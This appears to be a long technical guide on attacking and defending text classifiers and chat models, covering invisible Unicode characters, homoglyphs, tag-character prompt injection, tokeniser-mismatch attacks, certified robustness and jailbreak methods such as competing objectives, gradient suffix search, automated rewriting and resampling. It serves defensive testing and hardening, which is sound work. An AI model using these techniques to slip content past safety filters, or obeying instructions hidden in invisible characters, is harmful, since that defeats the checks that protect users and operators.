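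Deletion controls, such as the backspace character, remove a neighbouring character from the display but not from the stored text. In one example, adding five letters, each followed by a backspace, cut an insult's toxicity score from 96.8 to 8.2 per cent. Deletion attacks are the hardest kind to use in practice. Most systems don't copy deleted text to the clipboard, so the attacker usually has to send the control characters straight to an API. Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, found that most web browsers show visible traces of these characters.

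Synonym attacks may change a text's meaning, and with it the correct label. That is little concern here, because the correct label stays the same if the text on the screen does.

### How many changes the tests needed

Boucher and colleagues tested five open-source and three commercial models on five tasks. For each text, they used a genetic search to look for the most damaging places to make one to five changes. The search used a population of 32 candidates and at most ten rounds, or roughly 350 queries per text, and needed no access to the model's parameters. One change often did serious harm, and three broke most of the models.

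In one example, the Facebook model translated "And I think about my father" perfectly into French. With one invisible character inside "about", the French meant something like "And I think it's the end of the road for my father". With five, the output was mostly the word "Et" repeated.

The results for four of the open-source models, with up to five changes per text, were as follows.

| Task | Texts | Best result for the attacker | Did invisible characters work? |
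|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments (IBM) | 250 | Performance down by up to 75% | No |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another (Facebook) | 100 | Attacker's chosen label 80.0% of the time | Yes |
| Finding names of people, places and organisations | 500 | Chosen label on at least one word 90.2% of the time | No |
| Labelling emotions | 500 | Chosen label 79.2% of the time | No |

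The baseline for the last three figures is about 33 per cent. The attackers aimed for each of the three possible labels in turn, including the correct one, so they would have "succeeded" that often without changing anything. Invisible characters most likely failed on three of the models because those models' tokenisers discard them.

Hiding the confidence scores barely helped. On the sentence-pair task, attackers who saw only the model's label still got the label they wanted 79.6 per cent of the time. Withholding the scores therefore protects less against this attack than against word-by-word ranking.

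The number of characters involved in "one change" also depends on the kind of change. An invisible change adds one character, a homoglyph replaces one letter, a deletion adds two characters, and a reordering adds ten. Three reorderings therefore add 30 control characters to a sentence that may be short, and a filter can easily count them.

The commercial targets were Google Translate, Microsoft's Azure translation service and Google's Perspective. The samples were small, with 20 sentences for each translation service and 50 for Perspective, but every system tested was vulnerable to at least three of the four kinds of attack. Sentences altered to attack either translation service also damaged the other's output. *Fall of Giants* (2021) tested only zero-width characters, and *Invisible Threats* (2023) cites that attack as evidence that tools from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft were affected.

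Criminals used hidden characters to evade filters before researchers did. *Fall of Giants* describes a phishing campaign in late 2018 that put zero-width characters inside malicious links to get them past Microsoft's Office 365 filters. Phone networks don't remove such characters either. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports tests in which messages containing invisible characters and homoglyphs, sent by SMS and its successor RCS, arrived intact and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

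Boucher and colleagues reported their findings to the companies. More than two years later, Boucher found virtually no changes except at Google, whose translation service now withstood homoglyphs and invisible characters but not reordering controls. He also tested the chatbots that Microsoft and Google had added to their search engines. When he reordered a question or replaced all its letters with homoglyphs, the chatbots cited almost entirely different web pages than they did for the clean question. These alterations were much heavier than one to five changes, and the chatbots date from 2023, so the result doesn't show how vulnerable a current model is, but it is a reason to test one.

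### Hidden text that a language model can read

Unicode contains a block of "tag" characters, from U+E0000 to U+E007F, that mirror ordinary English letters, digits and punctuation. Almost no fonts display them. According to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), several leading LLMs nevertheless process them as ordinary text and follow instructions written in them. An attacker can therefore use them to add a message that the reader never sees, rather than to disguise a word.

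Cisco's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection* credits the security researcher Riley Goodside with first demonstrating prompt injection through invisible Unicode tag characters, against ChatGPT, on 11 January 2024. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024) reports that Microsoft had fixed a related flaw in its Copilot assistant by August 2024. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* describes its author's July 2025 report to Amazon that the company's coding assistant followed instructions hidden in a file as tag characters.

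In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested how often models follow invisible instructions by hiding an instruction to give a different answer in trivia questions. The study collected 8,308 responses from five OpenAI and Anthropic models. Without tools or any hint that something was hidden, the models gave the hidden answer at most 1.1 per cent of the time. When they could run code but had no hint, the rate was between 0 and 11 per cent. With both code and hints, it reached 98 to 100 per cent for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding.

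Graves applies the low figures to an attacker who controls only a document, since such an attacker cannot add hints to the system's instructions. This may understate the risk. In the Amazon case, the file itself contained a short visible instruction for the assistant to decode what followed, which made the attack more reliable.

The models also differed in which encoding they could read. Claude Opus 4 followed instructions hidden in tag characters up to 100 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 almost never did, but it followed instructions encoded in zero-width characters about 70 per cent of the time. Both companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently, so a filter should cover both encodings whichever model it protects.

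### When a filter and a model split words differently

A classifier that screens an LLM's inputs usually has a different tokeniser from the LLM, so the two split the same string into different tokens. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), random sequences of 20 tokens for DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, averaged about 35 tokens for Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. The difference is probably smaller for ordinary prose.

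In *The TokenBreak Attack*, Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025), from the security company HiddenLayer, added letters to certain words so that a filter misjudged the text but its intended target, an LLM or, in the case of spam, a person, could still understand it. The attack worked on filters whose tokenisers used byte pair encoding (BPE) or WordPiece, both common methods, but not on filters that used Unigram.

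The way these methods split text suggests why. BPE joins neighbouring fragments in a fixed order learned from training text, and WordPiece works from left to right, taking the longest fragment in its vocabulary each time. With either method, one added letter can change the split so that the familiar word no longer appears as a token. Unigram compares ways to split the whole string and picks the most probable, so it is more likely to keep the familiar word in one piece.

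Ordinary typing errors have a similar effect. In an example from *TokSuite* (2025), a multilingual version of BERT has a single token for "doctor" but splits "doctro" into "doc" and "tro". *TokSuite* found that such errors tend to disrupt tokenisers with many whole-word tokens more than those that use smaller pieces.

Switching a filter to a Unigram tokeniser would address the attack that HiddenLayer published, but might not stop an adaptive one. It also means retraining the filter, because a model's parameters only work with the tokeniser it was trained with. A tester can measure the gap between the filter and the model by sending both the same altered texts. The tester then counts only the texts that pass the filter and still get a meaningful answer from the model, because texts that neither can interpret are harmless.

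*Broken-Token* (2025) flags enciphered or otherwise garbled text by measuring the average number of characters per token. Such text breaks into many short tokens, so a low average is suspicious. The check needs almost no computation, but it is likely to miss a single altered word in a long message. It could also wrongly flag languages that were rare in the tokeniser's training text, since their words break into short tokens.

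### The checks, in order

The service first converts the incoming bytes into code points and rejects any bytes that do not form valid characters. Some programming languages, such as Java, store rarer characters, including tag characters, as two halves. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* shows that when a filter deletes a complete tag character, two stray halves can come together and form a new one. AWS's corrected filter also deletes stray halves and repeats the whole pass until nothing changes.

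Unicode can store some characters in more than one way. For example, "é" can be a single code point or an "e" followed by an accent. **Normalisation** converts equivalent strings to the same sequence of code points. The standard form is NFC. A looser form, NFKC, also merges variants such as full-width letters, but the Unicode Consortium warns that it loses information (it turns "10²" into "102", for example) and recommends it mainly for restricted uses such as identifiers.

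Neither normalisation form merges the Cyrillic "а" with the Latin "a". Normalisation merges different encodings of the same character, but these are different letters from different alphabets that look alike. The Cyrillic letter that looks like "p", for example, is pronounced "r". Replacing every such letter would corrupt Russian text. A service that only normalises its input is therefore still open to homoglyphs and most invisible characters.

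A filter should **remove or flag control characters**, and it needs to cover more than a short list of well-known ones. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested the 235 characters that Unicode classes as "control" or "format" and found 130 that were invisible in a terminal, a text document and a data file. Even a filter that covers both classes would miss variation selectors, which choose between versions of a character. Graves notes that other researchers have used these for invisible jailbreaks.

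Deleting reordering controls does not restore the order a reader sees. If the service strips them from the message about account 1234, the model still receives 4321. Boucher and colleagues recommend putting the characters into the order in which they appear on the screen. Doing this to all text would reverse ordinary Hebrew and Arabic words, because computers store their letters in reading order. It is safer to resolve or flag only the controls that override the normal direction, which everyday writing seldom needs. The service should then normalise the text again, because removing a character can leave a letter next to a separate combining accent.

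Testers can check for look-alike characters with the Unicode Consortium's table of characters that people may confuse. The table covers about 6,565 characters and is meant for detecting look-alikes, not for rewriting text, according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. It shouldn't be confused with NFKC normalization. For example, the table matches the old long "ſ" to "f", which it resembles, while NFKC converts it to "s", the letter it represents.

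Boucher suggests looking for words that mix alphabets. People often use two languages in a sentence but rarely two alphabets in a word, so a "paypal" with letters from two alphabets is suspicious. The service can flag the word, or map the odd letters to their look-alikes in the word's main alphabet. This won't catch look-alikes within one alphabet, such as the capital "I" that scammers used in "paypaI.com" in July 2000, or a short English word spelt entirely with Cyrillic look-alikes.

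The text should go to the tokenisers only after cleaning, and the filter and the model should receive the same cleaned string. If the filter checks a cleaned copy while the model gets the original, the attacker's hidden characters still reach the model. *Say Anything but This* (2026) explains that one string can correspond to several valid token sequences, so any later comparison, for example against a list of blocked phrases, should use the string and not the tokens.

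Turning each text into an image and reading it back with optical character recognition makes most of these steps unnecessary, because the model receives only what a person would see. In Boucher and colleagues' translation test, this stopped every invisible-character, reordering and deletion attack, and most homoglyph attacks. But the recognition software sometimes misread clean text, which lowered the quality score of ordinary translations by 6.2 per cent. That is a large loss for a service whose traffic is nearly all legitimate.

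### What strict filtering costs users

Some invisible characters are part of correct spelling. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives a Persian word that means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner and "names of" without it. A Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelt without the same character, and removing a zero-width joiner from the Sinhala name for Sri Lanka makes the first part look wrong. A filter that strips both characters everywhere would damage ordinary writing in these languages, and a team that tests only in English would not notice.

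Removing hidden characters also damages many emoji, which combine several symbols using zero-width joiners and split into separate symbols without them. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales consist of a black flag followed by tag characters, so a filter that removes all tags turns them into plain black flags. AWS considers this a minor loss, and for most businesses it probably is, but a filter can avoid it by allowing tags only in those exact sequences. The Unicode Consortium similarly permits joiners only between letters where the script needs them. It wrote those rules for identifiers such as web addresses, so a service that applies them to general text has to add exceptions, including for emoji.

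Right-to-left text often includes English names and numbers, and writers may use direction marks to keep these in the right place. Stripping the marks can scramble the displayed message. A service can avoid this by storing and displaying the original text and sending the cleaned version to the filter and the model. Rules about mixed alphabets also need exceptions, since Japanese combines several scripts without spaces between words.

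TextAttack, an open-source testing library, includes all four kinds of attack from *Bad Characters* as a ready-made test. It makes sense to run it with the cleaning steps switched on and off, and to report each kind separately, since a service may block zero-width spaces but not reordering. Testers should also run the cleaning steps on a large sample of legitimate messages and report the false positive rate for each language. If 2 per cent of a service's users write in Persian and the filter blocks half of their messages, the overall false positive rate rises by only about one percentage point.

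## Hardening a text classifier and measuring the gain

Once a service has removed hidden characters and look-alike letters, an attacker can still make changes that a reader can see, such as misspellings, synonyms and added words. A team would probably start by correcting the spelling, then train the classifier on adversarial examples, then reject odd-looking inputs. The most demanding defence is to prove that certain changes cannot alter the label.

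The team should measure clean accuracy and accuracy under attack on the same texts, before and after adding a defence. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered texts that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still labels correctly after an attack program has tried to alter them. For attacks that replace words with synonyms, that program is usually TextFooler.

Accuracy under attack can make a defence look stronger than it is, because the attack program may miss a change that would fool the classifier. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats it as an upper limit on robust accuracy, the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. Certified accuracy, the share for which this has been proved, is a lower limit.

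### Correcting the spelling first

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) puts a separate spelling corrector in front of the classifier. The corrector represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters in between, so "beuatiful" and "beautiful" have the same representation. It then uses the surrounding words to predict the intended word. A team can train the corrector once, on text with misspellings the team has added, and reuse it with several classifiers.

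The researchers attacked a BERT classifier of short film reviews by changing one letter inside a word, trying every possibility until the label flipped. Accuracy fell from 90.3 to 45.8 per cent. The corrector raised accuracy under attack to 75.0 per cent and reduced accuracy on clean text only slightly, to 88.3 per cent. An off-the-shelf spell checker raised accuracy under attack to only 67.0 per cent.

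A less accurate corrector defended the classifier better than the most accurate one. It replaced every word it didn't recognise with the neutral word "a", and got 10.6 per cent of words wrong. Another version passed such words to a second corrector with a larger vocabulary and got only 6.9 per cent wrong, but the classifier's accuracy under attack was lower, at 73.0 per cent. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the number of different outputs an attacker can produce. If a hundred misspellings of a word all become "a", the attacker has only one result to work with.

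Replacing unrecognised words with a neutral word lowers accuracy when those words are names. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, it cut accuracy on clean text from 89 to 84 per cent, because the corrector changed names that were spelled correctly. A service whose customers write about products or people should check for this.

Jones and colleagues tried a harsher attack that allowed one typo in every word. Under this attack, even "the movie was miserable" has more than 431 million versions. BERT with the corrector scored an average of 35.3 per cent across six tasks. Its true score under this attack is probably lower, because the search tried only a tiny fraction of the versions.

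One defence groups words that can turn into the same typo, as "at" and "aunt" can both become "aut", and gives the classifier only the most common word in each group. Most misspelled versions of a sentence then reduce to a few inputs, which can all be checked. With this defence, BERT labelled 71.3 per cent of texts correctly under every permitted typo, but its accuracy on text without typos fell from 86.2 to 76.1 per cent, a loss few services would accept.

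A spelling corrector can't stop synonym substitutions, because synonyms are spelled correctly. Jones and colleagues' grouping method may not extend to synonyms as easily as they think. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues linked each word to its neighbours, and those to their neighbours, and found that 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

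### Training on adversarial examples

In adversarial training, a team attacks its own classifier, adds the altered texts to the training data with their correct labels, retrains, and attacks again. Data augmentation is similar but takes less computation, because it adds randomly altered texts without searching for ones that fool the classifier.

The reported gains vary widely. Against one-letter misspellings, Pruthi and colleagues found that adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy under attack only from 45.8 to 47.0 per cent, and data augmentation lowered it to 41.0 per cent. The classifier learned to handle the altered words it had seen, but not alterations of new words.

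*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) reports far better results against an attack that adds ten tokens to the end of a text. On several tasks, five rounds of training cut the attack success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20, and further rounds cut it to below 5. Accuracy on unaltered text usually held steady or improved.

The position of the added text probably explains much of the difference. A model can learn to discount a strange ending, but a misspelling can appear in any word. When the researchers moved the added tokens to the start of the text, the protection did not hold reliably at any model size.

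A good score against the attack used in training can also be misleading. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, trained a small classifier against HotFlip, with up to three keyboard typos per review. The classifier scored 74.9 per cent against HotFlip, but only 25.8 per cent when they tested every permitted combination of typos, up to 1.4 million for one review. With synonyms, where no review had more than 5,136 versions, the score fell only from 76.8 to 74.6 per cent.

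In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) reported an attack success rate above 99 per cent against a group of classifiers that included an adversarially trained relative of BERT. The attack can delete words as well as replace them, and some deletions may have changed the correct label.

The slowest part of adversarial training is the search for altered texts. Jia and colleagues ruled out the method as too slow because their genetic attack took over three hours on 1,000 film reviews. Howe and colleagues limited the search time by attacking only 200 new examples per round. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes a white-box variant that trains on small numerical shifts that raise the model's loss, instead of on altered texts.

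### Detecting odd inputs

A detector leaves the classifier alone and rejects suspicious texts, or sends them to a person. One common signal is perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds a text. If the model gives the *n* tokens probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Suppose ordinary tokens have a probability of 1 in 50 and nonsense tokens 1 in 50,000. An ordinary text then has a perplexity of 50. Adding ten nonsense tokens to a 20-token message raises the perplexity to 500, which is easy to spot, but adding them to a 200-token message raises it only to about 69. Checking short stretches of text separately avoids this dilution but creates more chances for a false alarm.

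A detector that flags improbable text can be added without retraining the classifier. It requires an extra model run per message and produces some false positives, since part numbers, dialect and pasted code are also improbable. It will tend to miss synonyms that fit the sentence, and it can miss added text because an attacker can choose tokens to which a language model assigns high probability. Howe and colleagues built a perplexity filter and found that BEAST, an attack of this kind, got past it on a random sample of texts.

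### A certificate worked by hand

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to a text alters its label, so nobody has to search for a change that does. For example, suppose the simple sentiment classifier that adds up word weights is given the sentence "A superb performance saved a dull script", and three of the words have two permitted forms each, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 texts. The table gives made-up weights for the original classifier and for one retrained to treat synonyms more alike.

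| Permitted forms | Original weights | Weights after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| superb / splendid | 2.0 / 0.9 | 1.8 / 1.6 |
| saved / rescued | 0.4 / 0.3 | 0.4 / 0.3 |
| dull / tedious | −1.5 / −1.7 | −1.2 / −1.3 |
| Sum of the lowest weights | −0.5 | 0.6 |

The retrained classifier's lowest weights add up to 1.6 + 0.3 − 1.3 = 0.6. No combination can score less, so all eight texts stay positive. The original classifier's lowest weights add up to 0.9 + 0.3 − 1.7 = −0.5, so the certificate fails and proves nothing about the eight texts as a group.

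Because this classifier only adds, the lowest calculated value, −0.5, is the score of a real text, "A splendid performance rescued a tedious script", so an attack exists. In a network with several layers, the lowest calculated value may not be the score of any text, so a failed certificate doesn't show whether an attack exists.

The reduction here is small, from eight texts to six weights, but it grows quickly with the length of the text. The film reviews that Jia and colleagues used had a median of 10³¹ permitted versions.

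### Interval bound propagation

Jia and colleagues and Huang and colleagues applied the same idea to neural networks, using a method called interval bound propagation. In Jia and colleagues' version, the program takes the embeddings of all permitted forms of a word and records the lowest value ℓ and the highest value *u* at each position. It then works out how low and how high each result in the next layer could be. For a weighted sum with weights *a* and constant *b*,

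lowest result = Σ *a*ⱼℓⱼ (over positive *a*ⱼ) + Σ *a*ⱼ*u*ⱼ (over negative *a*ⱼ) + *b*

and swapping ℓ and *u* gives the highest. The program repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the logits. If the lowest possible logit for the correct class is above the highest possible logit for every other class, no permitted combination of words can change the label.

The intervals are often too wide, because the method ignores how values depend on each other. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, then *x* − *x* is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. The excess width grows from layer to layer. Jia and colleagues could certify only 0.1 per cent of reviews for an ordinarily trained convolutional network (CNN), a fairly small design that looks at a few neighbouring words at a time.

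They therefore trained the network to have narrow intervals, by minimising

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the worst-case loss

where κ sets the balance between the two. Certified accuracy on IMDB reviews rose to 74.2 per cent, and accuracy under a genetic attack was 75.0 per cent, so the true robust accuracy lies within a very narrow range. Data augmentation reached only 35.2 per cent under the same attack. The cost was a fall in clean accuracy from 89 to 81 per cent, and each pass through the training data took two to four times as long. Certifying 1,000 reviews afterwards took five seconds.

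Huang and colleagues limited the number of changes. A box around all the permitted characters would include texts with every character altered, so they used a tighter shape, made by taking each single change and stretching it by the maximum number of changes. With up to three typos per review, their classifier labelled 73.1 per cent of reviews correctly in the exhaustive check, compared with 25.8 per cent for the adversarially trained classifier. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 79.8 to 74.2 per cent.

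Neither team certified a model as deep as BERT. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds on BERT were too loose to use.

### Randomised smoothing

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids the problem of depth by treating the classifier as a black box. The method makes many copies of a text, replaces each word at random with one from a set of up to 100 related words, and chooses the label the classifier gives most often. The sets for a word and its synonym overlap, so swapping one for the other changes only some of the random copies.

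Suppose an attacker can swap three words, and the sets overlap by at least 95, 95 and 90 per cent. The original and altered texts then share at least 81.2 per cent of their random copies (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90), so each label's share of the vote can move by at most *q* = 0.188. The leading label could lose that much to the runner-up, so its lead must exceed 2*q*, or 0.376, to guarantee that the prediction stays the same.

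The program estimates the vote from 5,000 random copies, which adds a margin of about 0.046 to the required lead and brings it to 0.42. A vote of 80 to 20 passes, but a vote of 70 to 30 fails, although it would pass if those shares were exact rather than estimated. Unlike interval bounds, this guarantee is statistical, with at most a 1 per cent chance of certifying a text that is not robust.

Ye and colleagues certified 87.35 per cent of IMDB reviews with BERT. On Amazon reviews, which have five possible labels, they certified only 24.92 per cent with a CNN, still more than the 14.00 per cent certified with interval bounds. Accuracy also depended on the size of the word sets. On IMDB with a CNN, certified accuracy was 65.58 per cent with sets of 20 words and 81.16 per cent with sets of 100, both with clean accuracy of about 88 per cent. With sets of 1,000, clean accuracy fell to 67.54 per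 cent.

Training is simple because the team only has to add random substitutions, but certifying one message afterward takes thousands of model runs.

| Defence | Test | Clean accuracy, before → after | Accuracy under attack, before → after | Accuracy under every permitted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling corrector (Pruthi and colleagues) | BERT, one typo | 90.3 → 88.3% | 45.8 → 75.0% | Not known |
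| Word groups (Jones and colleagues) | BERT, a typo in any word | 86.2 → 76.1% | 6.6 → 73.4% | 71.3%, exact |
| Adversarial training (Huang and colleagues) | CNN, three typos | 79.8 → 79.0% | 36.5 → 74.9% | 25.8%, exact |
| Interval bounds (Huang and colleagues) | CNN, three typos | 79.8 → 74.2% | 36.5 → 73.1% | 73.1%, exact |
| Interval bounds (Jia and colleagues) | CNN, synonyms | 89 → 81% | 7.9 → 75.0% | At least 74.2% |
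| Smoothing (Ye and colleagues) | BERT, synonyms | 91% → not reported | 20.1% → not reported | At least 87.35%, statistical |

Rows from different papers cannot be ranked against each other. When Ye and colleagues ran Jia and colleagues' method with their own synonym list and sample of reviews, its certified accuracy was 79.74 per cent instead of 74.2. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reported that its 76.45 per cent on IMDB beat all its rivals, although Ye and colleagues had published a much higher figure two years earlier. In that paper's comparison, SAFER's clean accuracy dropped from 96 to 82 per cent.

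### What a narrow guarantee is worth

The synonym certificates cover only listed substitutions. Jia and colleagues allowed each word at most eight close neighbours, and their proof does not cover typos, insertions, deletions or paraphrases. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) argue in *S-GBT* that many certified defences assume, often unrealistically, that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms.

Even TextFooler can use words outside such a synonym list. Ye and colleagues reason that a classifier with 87.35 per cent certified accuracy must score at least that well under TextFooler's method, but this holds only if the attack keeps to their synonyms. Those synonyms need a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, while the original TextFooler accepts words above 0.7.

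Defenders of certification can argue that even a narrow guarantee removes a whole class of attack. If a text has an exact certificate, no listed swap will work on it, no matter how many queries the attacker sends or how well they know the defence. The attacker has to try something else, such as a misspelling or an added sentence, which a reader or a filter may notice more easily.

That is a real gain, but only for texts that have a certificate. About a quarter of the reviews in Jia and colleagues' test had none, and a spammer can rewrite a message until it no longer gets one. A certificate for a live message shows that the listed swaps would not change its label, but not that the label is correct.

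The remaining errors may be easier to manage. When the genetic attack fooled Jia and colleagues' certified model, the model had been more than 70 per cent confident about the original text in only 14 per cent of cases, compared with 92 per cent for the ordinary model. A service could send low-confidence texts to a person.

### Newer certificates and larger models

Certified training still works mainly on small models. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) limits how fast a model's output can change as its input changes. Bouri and colleagues also limit how fast that rate changes, and report 90.7 per cent certified accuracy on a Yahoo dataset. The first limit already caps the change in output, so the second presumably helps by making the trained model smoother rather than by tightening the proof. They derived their method only for CNNs and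 for LSTMs, an older design that reads text word by word.

A larger pretrained model may still need special training, even if it is more accurate on ordinary text. Under Pruthi and colleagues' one-letter attack, BERT's accuracy fell to 45.8 per cent, while that of a weaker model that read only whole words fell from 79.2 to 58.6 per cent. A whole-word model treats most misspellings as the same unknown word, whereas BERT splits them into many different sets of fragments.

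Howe and colleagues tested how model size affects attack success, using classifiers from one family with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. On IMDB reviews, their added-token attack succeeded almost 100 per cent of the time against the smallest model and under 20 per cent against the largest. On spam, however, the attack was more successful against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million. Results for a newer family, Qwen2.5, were also mixed. These attacks add strings of tokens, so the results may not apply to attacks that replace words with synonyms, and the models are much older than those available in late 2026.

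Model size helped more once adversarial training began. Larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach the same robustness, although each round took more computing power. They also kept most of their protection when the attacker inserted tokens 90 per cent of the way through the text instead of at the end.

When attackers and defenders both doubled their computing power, attackers benefited more at every model size tested. The gap shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually have the advantage if the trend continues.

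## Testing and strengthening a chat model's refusals

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) distinguish jailbreaks from adversarial examples by the attacker's goal, which is to get a competent answer from a chat model rather than to make a classifier err. They add that one jailbreak can often work on many different requests, and that a person can usually read it and understand the trick.

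Whether an attack is a jailbreak or a prompt injection depends on whose purpose the text serves. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, but is usually the victim of someone else's text in a prompt injection. Suppose a user pastes in a stranger's text without reading it. If the user found it on a forum where people promised it would unlock forbidden answers, this is a jailbreak, even though a stranger wrote it. If the text is an email the user only wanted summarized, and it contains an instruction to reveal the rest of the conversation, this is a prompt injection, even though the user pasted it in.

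Both labels fit if the pasted email asks for malware and the model writes it. The model has then obeyed untrusted text and produced something it should refuse to write for anyone. A tester should record two failures, because better refusals would fix only the second.

### Two reasons why refusals fail

A chat model first learns to predict text from a huge general collection. Developers then train it to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. Wei and colleagues propose two ways this combination of training fails.

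They call the first "competing objectives". Training rewards the model for following harmless instructions and for refusing harmful requests, and a prompt can make these two goals conflict. In one family of attacks, the prompt tells the model to begin its answer with an agreeable opening. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless. In ordinary writing, a refusal rarely follows an enthusiastic opening, so the model goes on to answer the harmful request. When the researchers replaced the opening with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers, which suggests that the agreeable opening had caused them.

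The second cause is "mismatched generalisation", which means that safety training covers fewer kinds of text than general training. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could read Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and symbols, but their safety training probably included few Base64 requests. They could therefore understand an encoded request without having learned to refuse it. Attackers can exploit the same gap with ciphers, rare languages and unusual output formats.

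Wei and colleagues built attacks from these two ideas and tried them on 32 requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests, and on 317 new ones. The attacks succeeded on over 96 per cent of the requests, including all 32 from the companies' tests.

They argue that making models larger will not remove the first cause, because the conflict lies in what training rewards. Larger models could make the second cause worse, since a more capable model can read more kinds of disguised text. Developers can add disguised requests to the safety training, but they have to add new kinds as models become able to read them.

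The explanation is still a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent one, but warns that researchers do not fully understand why safeguards fail under particular attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the second cause by combining techniques that a model resists individually. The theory is that the combination falls outside the model's safety training. Testing each known technique alone would miss such a weakness.

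### Searching for a string, or for a better wording

Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated the search for text to add to a harmful request. If *x* is the request and *y* an agreeable opening, the search looks for the added string *a* that

maximises *P*(*y* | *x* + *a*),

the probability that the model starts its answer with *y*. Like HotFlip, the method uses gradients to find promising token swaps, so it needs white-box access. The researchers searched over several requests and several open models at once, to find strings that would also work elsewhere. Transfer to commercial models varied enormously, from 66 per cent on Google's PaLM 2 to 2.1 per cent on Anthropic's Claude 2. The strings usually look like gibberish, so a perplexity filter can catch many of them.

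A second family of tests needs no gradients: an attacker LLM rewrites a request until another LLM answers it. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports such tests on three Anthropic models, run through an API with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The attacker was an open model without safety training, so it did not refuse to take part. The table gives the share of attempts that a panel of five judge models confirmed as harmful.

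| Test | How it works | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Explores a branching set of rewrites and drops weak branches | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR | Rewrites one prompt repeatedly in response to refusals | 7.66% | 4.70% (partial run) | Not run |
| PAP | Rewrites once, using a persuasion technique | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| H4RM3L | Applies fixed disguises such as encodings and role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

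Fixed disguises have almost stopped working on these models. H4RM3L succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8. Even if every success involved a different request, it succeeded on only 1 per cent of the requests, compared with 96 per cent for Wei and colleagues in 2023. The requests and the scoring differed, but hardly enough to explain such a large drop. Developers seem to have largely closed the second gap that Wei and colleagues identified for disguises the developers know about.

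Rewriting still works, usually within one or two steps, so a short test finds most of what a long one would. Fable 5.1 was also far weaker than its predecessor against persuasion. Franco used a newer attacker model in that round, which may explain some of the rise in persuasion's success rate, but probably not all of it, because TAP used the same attacker and its success rate rose much less. A tester therefore has to repeat the whole set of tests on every new version.

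An average success rate for attacks can hide a serious weakness in one category of request. Persuasion got Fable 5.1 to help with psychological manipulation in 45.6 per cent of attempts, six times persuasion's overall success rate against the model.

### Long conversations and repeated attempts

An attacker can also spread a request over many turns that each look innocent. In a related attack, many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills a long prompt with invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, to get the model to continue the pattern.

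In mass resampling, an attacker sends the same request many times, sometimes with small changes. This can work because an LLM usually picks its tokens partly at random, so it may refuse a request hundreds of times and then answer it. Wei and colleagues mostly switched this randomness off to make their results repeatable, which is suitable for comparing attacks but would hide rare failures.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that covers both methods. Attacker models hold a conversation with the target and adjust their approach after each answer. When an attacker gets *n* attempts, the target passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so the pass rate falls as *n* grows. The result for *n* = 1 alone is therefore little evidence of how well a model would resist an attacker who can make a thousand attempts. GPT-6 Astra did better than OpenAI's earlier models,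 even though the attackers in this test differed considerably from the ones used in its training.

### Scoring the answers

Wei and colleagues sorted answers into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases. They did not score accuracy or quality, because they were studying how to get past a refusal. A provider who wants to know how much harm an attack could do needs a stricter measure.

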